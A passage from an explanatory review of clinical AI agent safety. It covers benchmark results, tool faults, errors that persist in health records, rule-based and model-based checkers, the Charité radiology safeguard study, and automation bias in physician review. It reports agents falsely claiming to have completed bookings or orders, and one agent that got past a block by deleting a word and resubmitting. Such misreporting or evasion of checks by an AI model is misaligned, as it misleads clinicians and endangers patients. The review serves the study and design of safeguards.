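With GPT-5.4, ICU-Evo gained almost 20 percentage points in Hit@5 over retrieval, but its harmful-recommendation rate roughly doubled, from 0.234 to 0.473. Nearly half of its recommendations matched a red flag. A hospital that compared the two systems only on Hit@5 would choose the one with the higher rate of harmful recommendations.

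Better coverage doesn't necessarily mean more harmful recommendations, though. With Gemini, adding a summary of the patient's history to the current data raised Hit@5 from 0.395 to 0.525 and roughly halved the harmful-recommendation rate. ICU-Evo's figures are somewhat doubtful. Its scores on Hit@5 and a second measure of coverage are identical for the two models, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Removing any one of the five kinds of memory from the Gemini version also cut its harmful-recommendation rate from 0.300 to less than 0.10. It is odd that five different changes had almost the same effect, but the team ran each setup only once, so an unusually high original rate could explain it.

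One of ICU-Evo's clearest mistakes involved a 55-year-old woman with bleeding around the brain and high pressure inside the skull. Mannitol or concentrated saline can lower that pressure by drawing water out of the brain, but her blood was already too concentrated, with a sodium level of 155 mEq/L. The physicians allowed either treatment only as a last resort, but ICU-Evo recommended such treatment anyway. Its memory included an earlier hypothesis that she would need aggressive treatment for the pressure, but its record of trends did not include her sodium.

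More generally, agents often recognised part of a syndrome and proposed the full standard treatment bundle before ruling out contraindications. A language model sorted 394 of the potentially harmful recommendations by type. The largest group (135) concerned blood pressure and circulation, including drugs that raise blood pressure. Others concerned fluids, blood thinners, and ventilation or sedation.

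The paper's example of anchoring is less clear-cut. A patient with a long-standing heart defect normally had a blood oxygen level of 85% to 93%. The level had once dropped to 77% despite maximum oxygen, and ICU-Evo stored the hypothesis that the patient had low oxygen that treatment couldn't correct. Three days later, when the patient was stable, ICU-Evo recommended continuing oxygen to keep the level at 88% to 92%. The physicians had warned against aiming above 95% and said to give oxygen only if the level fell below 85% or the patient had symptoms. The recommended target was below 95%, but continuing oxygen conflicted with the advice on when to give it. Software compared the recommendations with the red flags by similarity of meaning, so it may have counted some debatable cases as harmful.

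The agents were also poor at judging whether a patient was improving, stable or deteriorating. The best agent was right in 45.9% of periods. Because 63% of patients were stable at the time, a program that always answered "stable" would have scored higher, although it would have missed every deterioration.

### Tool failures

A tool can fail with an error message or return a believable but wrong result. Kraishan calls these loud and quiet failures. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a believable wrong result. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call had worked, so some of the apparent detections of wrong results were probably false alarms. Adding an instruction to check every result made no difference.

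The wrong numbers differed from the true ones by 20% to 60%. A 20% error could turn a normal potassium level of 4.2 into a low one of about 3.4, and the agent would then order potassium for a patient who didn't need it. Because 3.4 is a plausible value, the agent would have to compare it with another source, such as the original laboratory report, to catch the error.

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested tool faults in a simulated patient record, using tasks from MedAgentBench. They introduced six kinds:

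- a tool that no longer accepts a parameter the agent uses
- a temporary service error
- stale or incomplete data
- data from another patient
- sources that conflict
- a write action with an unclear outcome

The tests covered eight small open models, one of them in two settings. On the tasks each agent could complete without a fault, failure rates ranged from 32.2% to 67.8% when a fault was present. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on did best without faults, completing 87.8% of all tasks, but it completed 44.8% of runs with faults. Larger commercial models may cope better, but the study didn't test them.

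Write actions with unclear outcomes are especially dangerous. Suppose the potassium agent sends an order and receives a timeout message. It would get the same message whether the record system created the order before the connection failed or never received it. Trying again could therefore leave the patient with two orders for 30 mmol, while not trying again could leave the patient with none.

Zhan and colleagues created 60 cases in which the write action had succeeded but the reply left the outcome unclear. When instructed to retry, Qwen3-8B created duplicate entries in 51 of them, compared with five without any special instruction. The team's remedy, MedGuard, searches the record for a matching entry before and after the write action, and repeats the action only if no new entry has appeared. It produced no duplicates in these cases.

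MedGuard also checks whether data are current and belong to the right patient. Across the models, it raised the share of tasks completed correctly and without forbidden changes by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points, counting only tasks that each model could complete without faults. But with Llama-3.1-8B, runs with forbidden changes rose from 125 to 174 out of 202. MedGuard also failed in all 60 cases for each of the four models tested when a new entry took time to appear in searches, because an empty search no longer meant that the order was missing.

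An agent can misuse a tool that works correctly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested whether agents skipped a necessary tool, ignored its result, invented its output or called a tool unnecessarily. The best of 19 models avoided all four faults in 86.33% of tasks across medicine and four other fields.

### Claims of completion and PatientAgentBench

An agent's final message can be wrong even when its clinical decision is right. Some *PhysicianBench* agents, for example, described an order in a note without placing it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a user asks an agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic it has done so. The software rejects the change, but the agent can still send the confirmation. If it does, the clinic's staff would have no reason to pursue the correction, and a doctor might later prescribe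 a drug the patient is allergic to.

A false claim can also come from the software that runs the agents. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system that Wang and colleagues examined, a content filter shut down the lead agent, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested ten models as agents that deal directly with patients. Each ran on the same 1,200 simulated patients and could use 15 tools to do things such as book appointments, request refills and message a doctor. Another language model played the patient, who might be cooperative, anxious or skeptical. Two further models then read the whole conversation, including the tool calls, and scored it from 1 to 5 on six aspects of quality. An average of 3 or more was a pass.

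Pass rates for clinical safety ranged from 56% to 99%. The four leading models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, passed in 98% or 99% of conversations (the paper's text gives 97% to 99%). A 98% pass rate still means about 24 failures in 1,200 conversations. The weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, often told patients it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had made no tool call, which the leading models didn't do.

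When the leading models failed on safety, they had almost always recognised a mental health emergency but left out a crisis line number. Some Claude models also told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the system had booked July 3, because they failed to check what a tool returned. Both problems are fairly simple to fix, since ordinary software can display a crisis number or copy the date directly from the booking.

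Triage, the judgement of how urgently a patient needs care, was harder. The leading models passed in 76% to 88% of conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in only 36%, though it passed 94% on safety. All the models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worse with routine requests from patients with complicated illnesses, such as a change of pharmacy for someone with worsening symptoms and a history of suicidal thoughts. They often completed these requests without asking how the patient was.

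These scores depend heavily on the evaluators. The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the two top-ranked models. The judging was blind, but they may still have scored answers like their own more highly. Clinicians who scored a sample of 75 conversations gave safety scores almost a full point higher on average than the judges did, so the judges were strict overall, but they could still have favored some models over others. The benchmark also deliberately included many complicated cases, so its failure rates don't estimate those in an ordinary clinic.

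### Errors that persist in the record

A false statement that an agent writes in the health record can last much longer than one it gives to a patient. The patient may question it, but clinicians and other agents who later read the record take it as fact.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, already produce such errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that two language models confirmed in a strict review. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where none could have taken place. In another case, a clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly retracted it, but the notes recorded it as given.

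The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally have supplied names and dates. Excluding errors explained by this lack of access, the rate was 24.8%. On a sample of the same notes, the rate ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard of review. Clinicians who checked 33 of the reported errors agreed with 32, so the errors appear to be real even though the rate is uncertain.

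An agent that later reads the telephone note would find a normal examination recorded and might decide that the patient doesn't need one. If the agent repeats the finding in a referral letter, a specialist will see it in two documents and may think the second confirms the first. The letter is also less likely than the note to mention that the consultation took place by telephone, which is the one detail that would expose the error.

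*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured this effect in chains of agents, each of which received only the previous agent's text. Without checks, 60.7% of false claims survived to the end. Checking the final text reduced this only to 58.4%, because the earlier agents had removed the information needed to verify the claims. With checks at every handover, 16.2% survived. The chains weren't clinical, but the result suggests that a summary in a patient's record should keep links to the original results and their dates.

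Correcting the record may not undo the effects of an error. Suppose an agent renews a drug because the allergy list is empty, and a nurse later adds the missing allergy. Someone must still find and cancel the renewal. *Always-OnAgents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found no clinical system that had been shown to reverse an action after the record that justified it was corrected. A mistaken entry can also survive in summaries and in the agent's own memory.

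Text hidden in a document can redirect an agent that reads it, so an agent shouldn't treat everything in a patient's record as an instruction.

### From simulations to real patients

Researchers can use simulations to test faults that would be unethical to create on a ward, such as giving an agent another patient's results or breaking a tool halfway through an order. They can also repeat the same case with and without the fault. These experiments provide good evidence about what causes an agent to fail, but little about how often agents fail in hospitals, because the researchers choose which faults to introduce and how frequently.

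A simulation also detects only the errors its grading program is written to check. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) removed a laboratory check from 38 successful MedAgentBench runs, and the benchmark's original grader accepted all 38. An agent that skips such a check may give the right dose to most patients but a dangerous one to a patient whose result has changed.

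A forbidden change in a simulated record would not necessarily injure a patient in a real hospital. A pharmacist might stop a duplicate potassium order, or a nurse might give both doses. None of these simulations included the hospital staff who would make those decisions.

A fair judgement also requires a comparison with human care, which has errors too. In *RealICU*, physicians reviewed 2,196 actions that clinicians had taken and rated 5.19% of them potentially harmful. At least one such action occurred in 10% of the half-hour periods. The 5.19% is far below the 47.3% for ICU-Evo with GPT-5.4, but the two figures come from different methods. Physicians judged the clinicians' actions directly, while software compared the agent's recommendations with a list. For clinical notes, Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of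 notes by physicians.

Evidence from routine use is more limited. Fox and colleagues also cite a pilot in which physicians reviewed 356 AI drafts of their own notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. The pilot did not measure injuries to patients.

Documented incidents with older software show that the simulated faults are realistic. Electronic ordering led to duplicate potassium orders in two intensive care units, and the automatic warfarin block delayed treatment for four patients. Similar incidents involving agents could be hard to recognise, because a duplicate order looks the same in the record whether a doctor forgot the first one, an agent's search missed it or a timeout made the agent send it twice. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the agent's full log of tool calls, including what each one returned.

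## Automatic checks before an action takes effect

Before an agent's tool call takes effect, a hospital can have software inspect it, refuse it, send it back for correction or pass it to a person.

In the unsafe run of the potassium case, the agent proposes 30 mmol of oral potassium even though the patient's kidneys are failing and a colleague's order for 30 mmol is already active.

### Permissions and input formats

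The simplest limit is to withhold a tool. An agent without an ordering tool can draft the potassium order but can't place it. A hospital could also let the agent order potassium tablets but not infusions, and limit those orders to 40 mmol at a time on one ward. The unsafe order would meet these conditions, because permissions depend on the kind of action, not on whether it suits the patient.

A fixed input format makes the agent fill in set fields, such as patient number, drug code, dose, unit and route. The software would reject a dose of "30" with no unit, but it would accept this order too.

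Fixed input formats still prevent many mistakes. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, gave GPT-5 the 300 MedAgentBench tasks and a written safety policy, and programmed 23 of the policy's rules. The agent broke at least one of those rules in 39% of runs when it wrote its own requests to the record server, and in 23% when it used eight tools with fixed input formats.

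### Written rules

Hand-written rules return here as limits on agents. The earlier potassium rule starts from a laboratory result and suggests a dose, whereas a rule that limits an agent starts from a proposed action and decides whether it may go ahead. For this order, a hospital might write the following (the thresholds are invented):

```
before a potassium order takes effect:
    refuse if the potassium result belongs to another patient
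    refuse if the result is more than 8 hours old
    refuse if the patient already has an active potassium order
    refer to a pharmacist if creatinine has risen by half since yesterday
    refuse if any of these checks fails to run
    otherwise allow
```

The third check finds the duplicate and the fourth finds the kidney problem. The software should run every check even after one fails. If the software stopped after finding the duplicate, the agent might drop its own order and finish, and a nurse could still give the colleague's 30 mmol to a patient with failing kidneys.

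These rules need the same maintenance as older ones. If a drug's code changes, the third check could miss the colleague's order, much as a code change stopped the amiodarone alert in Boston.

Some requirements can't be turned into rules that code enforces. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 34 of the 57 requirements in the policy for a health-record agent. For 29 of these, a simple mechanism was enough, such as comparing the request with the record or requiring the user to confirm it. The requirements that code couldn't enforce included instructions that depend on common sense and a ban on invented information. The team also didn't program ten of the enforceable requirements because doing so required medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A language model had drafted the policy, so the share of requirements that code can enforce might be different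 for a hospital's own policy.

With the 23 rules in force, violations fell to zero, as they had to, because the same rules both defined and blocked them. The rise in task success from 59% to 67% is more informative. It probably happened because each refusal came with a reason that the agent could use to correct its request.

A safeguard can make an agent less successful if it rejects requests without giving a useful reason. In one set of tasks, Zhan and colleagues' tool-checking software, MedGuard, cut the success rate of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 66% to 41%. The software replaced the server's detailed error messages with a generic one, and the agent kept repeating invalid requests.

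Even so, enforcing checks usually worked better than asking the agent to make them. In their main comparison, Zhan and colleagues gave some agents a checklist covering the patient's identity, the evidence and the outcome of each write action. Three of the four models completed 51% to 69% of runs with tool faults when given the checklist, compared with 72% to 92% under MedGuard. The fourth model showed no clear difference.

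Rules can also be so strict that the agent becomes useless. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to turn the full policy from Hong and colleagues into rules, then applied them to recorded runs. The rules included an allergy check before any drug order and a limit of one patient per session. They blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write anything, even on routine tasks. A hospital couldn't use an agent that is blocked this often, though Mondl and colleagues present the result as broader coverage. Two rules, which required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, were triggered 416 times each, compared with three times for the allergy check.

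### A second model as checker

A language model can check for problems that no rule covers. It receives the proposed action and the evidence, and returns a verdict before the action takes effect. For the potassium order, the evidence must include the kidney results, even if the agent never looked them up.

Ghafouri measured what such checkers catch by planting mistakes in correct MedAgentBench runs, including runs on extra potassium and magnesium tasks written for the study. This produced 416 faulty copies, each with one mistake of a known type. Six open models judged the faulty and correct runs separately, so a model gained no credit for calling everything unsafe. A rule-based checker examined the same runs.

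The table gives the percentage of mistakes that each method caught. The judges had the tool calls, the record system's replies and the agent's reasoning.

| Planted mistake | Rule-based checker | Majority of the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100 | 100 |
| Right number, wrong unit | 30 | 100 |
| Action that contradicts the laboratory result | 100 | 85 |
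| Skipped laboratory check | 100 | 95 |
| Misreported value | 70 | 35 |
| Action reported but not carried out | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0 | 100 |
| All mistakes | 71 | 87 |

Together, the two methods caught 97% (95% confidence interval 95% to 98%). They complement each other because they tend to miss different errors. The rule-based checker missed every wrong code because it had no rule about codes, while the judges were weakest on misreported values, which the checker could often compare with the record.

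When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. They did much better when they could see the record system's replies. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall benefit and made misreported values harder to detect, perhaps because the reasoning often repeated the wrong value. A review of 40 mistaken "safe" verdicts found nine in which the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

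Medical training didn't make a model a safer judge. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

As in sepsis prediction, a larger share of warnings are false when errors are rare. If 1% of an agent's runs contained a mistake, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% of runs contained one.

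The 97% probably overstates what a hospital would achieve. The runs were short and each contained a single mistake, in one simulated record. Ghafouri also designed both the mistakes and the rules for finding them.

Missing information is much harder for a model to detect than added or altered information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared clinical notes with copies that contained one planted error. The models judging them scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the model listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods caught 37% of flawed notes, with false alarms on 6%.

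Ghafouri's judges probably found skipped laboratory checks easily because the tasks stated which checks to make. A hospital could give its potassium checker a similar list that includes kidney function and existing orders.

### Escalation, logging and reversal

If a rule or checker can't settle a question, the software can hold the action and send the reasons to a person. It also needs a default for when nobody answers. The order can usually wait at a potassium level of 3.2, but holding an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis could do more harm than releasing it.

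A log should record each proposed action, the data behind it, the result from every rule and checker, and what finally happened. If the log includes refused actions, a hospital can count refusals by rule and find the rules that mostly stop correct actions.

Logging an action doesn't make it reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A log might meet only the first condition. An agent with the *PhysicianBench* tools would fail the second because those tools can't remove an order.

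Once a nurse has given the potassium, cancelling the order no longer helps. Doctors can treat a high potassium level, but that compensates for the mistake without undoing it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible when compensating for it is impossible or too burdensome. By that definition, a reversible order can become irreversible once the drug is given.

Restoring an old copy can also erase later changes. In file tests by Waghmare and Sufi, it erased changes that someone else had made since the earlier version. If a hospital restored a whole medication list to remove one bad order, it could delete a drug that a doctor had just added. Cancelling only the bad order is safer.

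Few developers have built ways to undo an agent's actions. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* had a way to roll back changes, and even fewer could reverse effects outside the agent's own memory. Automatic checks therefore have to stop most of the serious mistakes before they take effect.

### The Charité study

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, tested several of these layers together in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*. They built a simulated radiology department with invented patients. Agents had to record whether anyone had communicated a finding, prepare the radiology part of a draft for a tumour board (a meeting that plans cancer treatment), or update the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

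There were 48 base scenarios, 16 for each kind of task. All had a version with consistent documents, and 43 also had a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter might place a collapsed lung on the left when the department's own report put it on the right. None of these statements contained instructions to the agent. Six agents worked through all 91 variants under three settings, for a total of 1,638 episodes:

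- Permissions only, which included standard checks on access, input format and patient identity.
- Permissions plus 11 written rules. These checked, for example, that a cited report existed, was the current version and belonged to the right examination.
- Permissions, rules and a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which checked every write action that passed the rules. It could read all the documents available to the agent.

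When the software blocked an action, it gave the agent a reason, and the agent could revise the action twice. A separate program then compared the entries with a standard that three radiologists had set. An error was rated high severity if it could have immediate consequences for the patient, as when the agent wrongly ruled out a blood clot in the lung.

| Setting | Episodes with a high-severity error (95% confidence interval) | Consistent documents | Misleading statement | Task success |
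|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7–26.2) | 14.9% | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| Plus rules | 16.7% (11.0–22.3) | 11.5% | 21.6% | 63.4% |
| Plus rules and checker | 13.2% (8.0–18.4) | 8.3% | 17.4% | 64.9% |

The two layers together lowered the error rate by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. Rules alone lowered it by 2.8 points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 6.1 to a rise of 0.5, so they may have had no effect. Adding the checker to the rules lowered it by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). With both layers, 17.4% of the misleading variants (9.7 to 25.0) still ended in a high-severity error.

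The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

Of 502 high-severity violations, 45% arose when the agent wrote its entry, 55% when it reported the task complete, and none while it was retrieving documents. A typical completion error was closing a task without sending a required question to a doctor. In some cases the agent had mentioned the unresolved problem but not escalated it. This happened often with Gemma-4-31B as an agent, whose permissions-only error rate fell from 21.9% to 8.3% when the team rated such cases as less severe.

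The agents usually found the misleading document but treated its claim as reliable, so making them read more would not have solved the problem. They opened the document in 83% of episodes, and the rate was the same whether or not a high-severity error followed. Of the high-severity false statements written in these variants, 58% cited the document as their source. MiniMax M3 was an exception and often made errors without opening the document.

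In one case, a rule successfully blocked an entry in which GLM-5.3 had included a potentially misleading note. A scan had revealed an unexpected blood clot in the lung, and the record contained no sign that anyone had told the referring doctor. The note said that another finding, from the previous day's X-ray, had been communicated, which could have suggested that the doctor already knew about the clot. The rule applied because the X-ray report belonged to a different examination. The agent removed the note and asked for someone to tell the doctor.

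But most blocks stopped a correct action. With rules alone, 125 of 196 blocks (64%) were unnecessary. Half of those came from one rule that rejected any status claim that had no defined check, and it mostly rejected correct statements that a task was complete. With the checker added, 404 of 595 blocks (68%) were unnecessary, or about three unnecessary blocks for every four episodes. On practice cases before the study, the checker had blocked three or four of 20 correct sequences.

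Agents don't develop alert fatigue, so an unnecessary block usually led only to another attempt, and task success didn't measurably fall. If the software sent each block to a clinician instead, staff would get too many false alarms, as they did with older alerts. But some blocks stopped the work altogether. In one episode, the safeguards wrongly rejected MiniMax M3's summary four times, and the agent never saved it.

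A justified block didn't always prevent the error. Of 170 episodes with at least one justified block, 41 still ended with a high-severity error. One agent recorded a lung clot as "definitely absent", citing an older scan from another hospital, and described the result as final. A rule blocked the entry because nobody had released a final report. The agent deleted the word "final" and resubmitted the rest, and the software accepted it.

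The team repeated the test for two agents with a more capable checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It blocked about half as many actions, but a similar share of its blocks were unnecessary. Errors did not fall (the estimate was 2.1 points higher, with an interval from 4.3 lower to 8.4 higher).

**Limits.** The study's scenarios were synthetic, in German and text-only, so the rates don't predict errors in a working department. The main results are averages across six agents, from an analysis the team describes as exploratory, and no single agent showed a clear benefit. A Claude model helped draft the scenarios, which may have favoured Claude Sonnet 5.5. No independent radiologist checked the scoring of the agents' episodes. The study didn't test hidden instructions designed to manipulate an agent.

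### Errors that satisfy every rule

Rules worked well in both studies when software could look up the answer. For example, software can check whether two patient numbers match, whether a newer version has replaced a report, or whether a statement cites a source. A hospital can enforce these checks every time if someone has written the rules and connected them to the right data.

A rule can't detect a false statement that sounds plausible. The older scan in the lung-clot case was a real document about the right patient, and it did describe the clot as absent. The mistake was treating it as evidence of the patient's condition two days later. A rule can require a scan from the same day, but each new kind of misleading statement would need another rule.

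This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Ghafouri's rules and judges caught 97% of planted mistakes, most of which contradicted the task or the record. At Charité, a similar combination removed only a third of high-severity errors, many of which were supported by a document in the record. The studies also measured different things, since Ghafouri counted detected mistakes and the Charité team counted errors that remained after the agents revised their work.

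Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source, requiring agents to record uncertainty when sources disagree, and having a person confirm that a task is complete. The first two measures work only if the record contains the conflicting evidence. Suppose the potassium patient came from another hospital with a letter wrongly stating that staff there gave no potassium before the transfer. The letter is recent, belongs to the right patient and conflicts with nothing in the record, so neither the rules nor the checker could detect the error. A phone call to the other hospital might reveal it, and a repeat blood test would show whether the patient still needed potassium.

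## What human review can and cannot catch

A doctor reviewing the potassium order could have phoned the other hospital, which none of the automatic checks would have done. That is a good reason to have a person approve an agent's actions. But the person has to be able to notice the error, and in experiments doctors often accept wrong advice even when they could have noticed it was wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

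A reviewer needs time, the relevant data, the competence to judge the data and the authority to reject an order. Suppose the potassium agent drafts its order for 30 mmol and a doctor must approve it. If the screen shows only the potassium level of 3.2 and the dose, the order looks right because it follows the hospital's instructions exactly. The doctor also needs to see the kidney results and the colleague's order. They must know how failing kidneys handle potassium and have a minute to connect these facts. They must also be able to reject the draft and stop the colleague's order.

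Clinicians don't always get a chance to read the AI output they are given to review. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. Clinicians received a transcript and summary of the chat before they saw the patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they'd had no chance to read them.

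*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated case in which AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A reviewer could find that omission only by checking the transcript. Reviewers in the study could either message the patient or request another consultation. Some said afterwards that they had too little freedom to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care.

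### Reviewing a sequence of actions

With older decision support, a clinician judged one recommendation at a time. Someone reviewing an agent's work has to find out what the agent looked up, what it didn't look up, what it has already changed and whether its report matches the record. At 20 seconds each, checking the 27 tool calls of an average *PhysicianBench* task would take nine minutes, possibly longer than doing the task by hand. A busy reviewer will probably read only the agent's summary, which may describe orders the agent never placed.

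Refusing to approve an agent's last step doesn't undo the earlier ones. Suppose an agent preparing a patient's discharge books a follow-up appointment, tells the pharmacy to pack the drugs and cancels tomorrow's blood test. It then asks a doctor to approve the discharge letter. The doctor decides the patient should stay and refuses, but the blood test is still cancelled, and the doctor may not know. The reviewer therefore needs a list of every write action so far, as well as the one awaiting approval. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) quotes a nurse who would want to know "what it has done and where things have been changed".

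Some agents will act without waiting for approval. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, call this "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the system works independently while people monitor it and take over difficult cases. They compare the monitor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. This arrangement depends on the agent recognising its own limits, which was a weakness of every system in CliniCARE-Bench.

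### Before the action, afterwards or in a sample

The timing of a review determines which harms it can still prevent.

| Timing | Potassium example | Harm it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | A doctor approves each order | Harm to this patient | Treatment waits for the reviewer |
| Afterwards | A pharmacist reads every new order within an hour | Harm from doses that nobody has given yet | A nurse may give the dose first |
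| In a sample | A pharmacist reads one order in 20 each week | Harm to later patients from a recurring fault | Most faulty orders go unread |

Existing services have clinicians review the AI's work at different points. According to Vedadi and colleagues, licensed clinicians at K Health, a US virtual care company, read the AI's interview with the patient, and a physician must explicitly approve every prescription. At Alan, another telehealth company, a doctor must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over the conversation. That is fast enough to correct most advice, but a patient could act on a wrong reply before the doctor reviews it.

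A review that comes too late to stop a dose can still limit the injury by prompting a repeat blood test.

Sampling takes little staff time but is poor at finding rare errors. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 orders are dangerous and a pharmacist reads 50 chosen at random. The sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one dangerous order. Reading 250 would raise that to about 94%, but the pharmacist would still have to recognise the error. Sampling is much better at finding a fault that affects one order in five. It therefore suits a system that the hospital already knows has a low error rate, which is why Utah's pilots of AI prescribing relax review in stages.

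Hospitals can also match the review to the risk. Pan, Liu and Liu propose four criteria in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*: how much harm a wrong recommendation could do, how urgent and reversible the action is, how uncertain or disputed the output is, and whether bias against some groups is likely. Low-risk tasks that are easily reversed would get a brief check. For high-risk tasks, the clinician would have to reason independently and record why they agree with the output, and the most serious would go to another reviewer. The scheme is sensible, but they built it from existing literature and haven't tested it.

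### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when it conflicts with one's own judgement or the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

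| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't predict how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice.

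Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the problem. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases.

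The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the entire gap came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower with flawed advice. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional.

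The trial paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of receiving wrong advice from the loss of the correct advice that the other group received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did measure their accuracy without AI. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy well below that baseline, so misleading advice does seem to cause harm of its own. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, which is a bad sign for human review of agents, because their work is harder to check than a single diagnosis.

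Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. A hospital could make reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, but this would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Better warnings help somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light signal based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to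 13.9). In effect, the signals directed physicians to the doubtful cases, but they would help less with an error that the other models also accepted, such as a plausible false statement in a transfer letter.

Telling doctors that they are responsible may not be enough. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned doctors to different statements about who was accountable, and analysed results from 96 of them. For each of ten written cases, the doctors made an initial diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their answer.

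| Who was responsible | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
| The physician, fully | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers, equally | 49.6% |
| "Dynamic" responsibility, with cues where physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no measurable difference. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, though that difference could be due to chance. It also made the physicians' confidence match their results less closely. The dynamic version raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Each group had only 24 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, a prompt at the moment of disagreement seems more useful than a general reminder that the doctor is accountable.

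### Loss of skill

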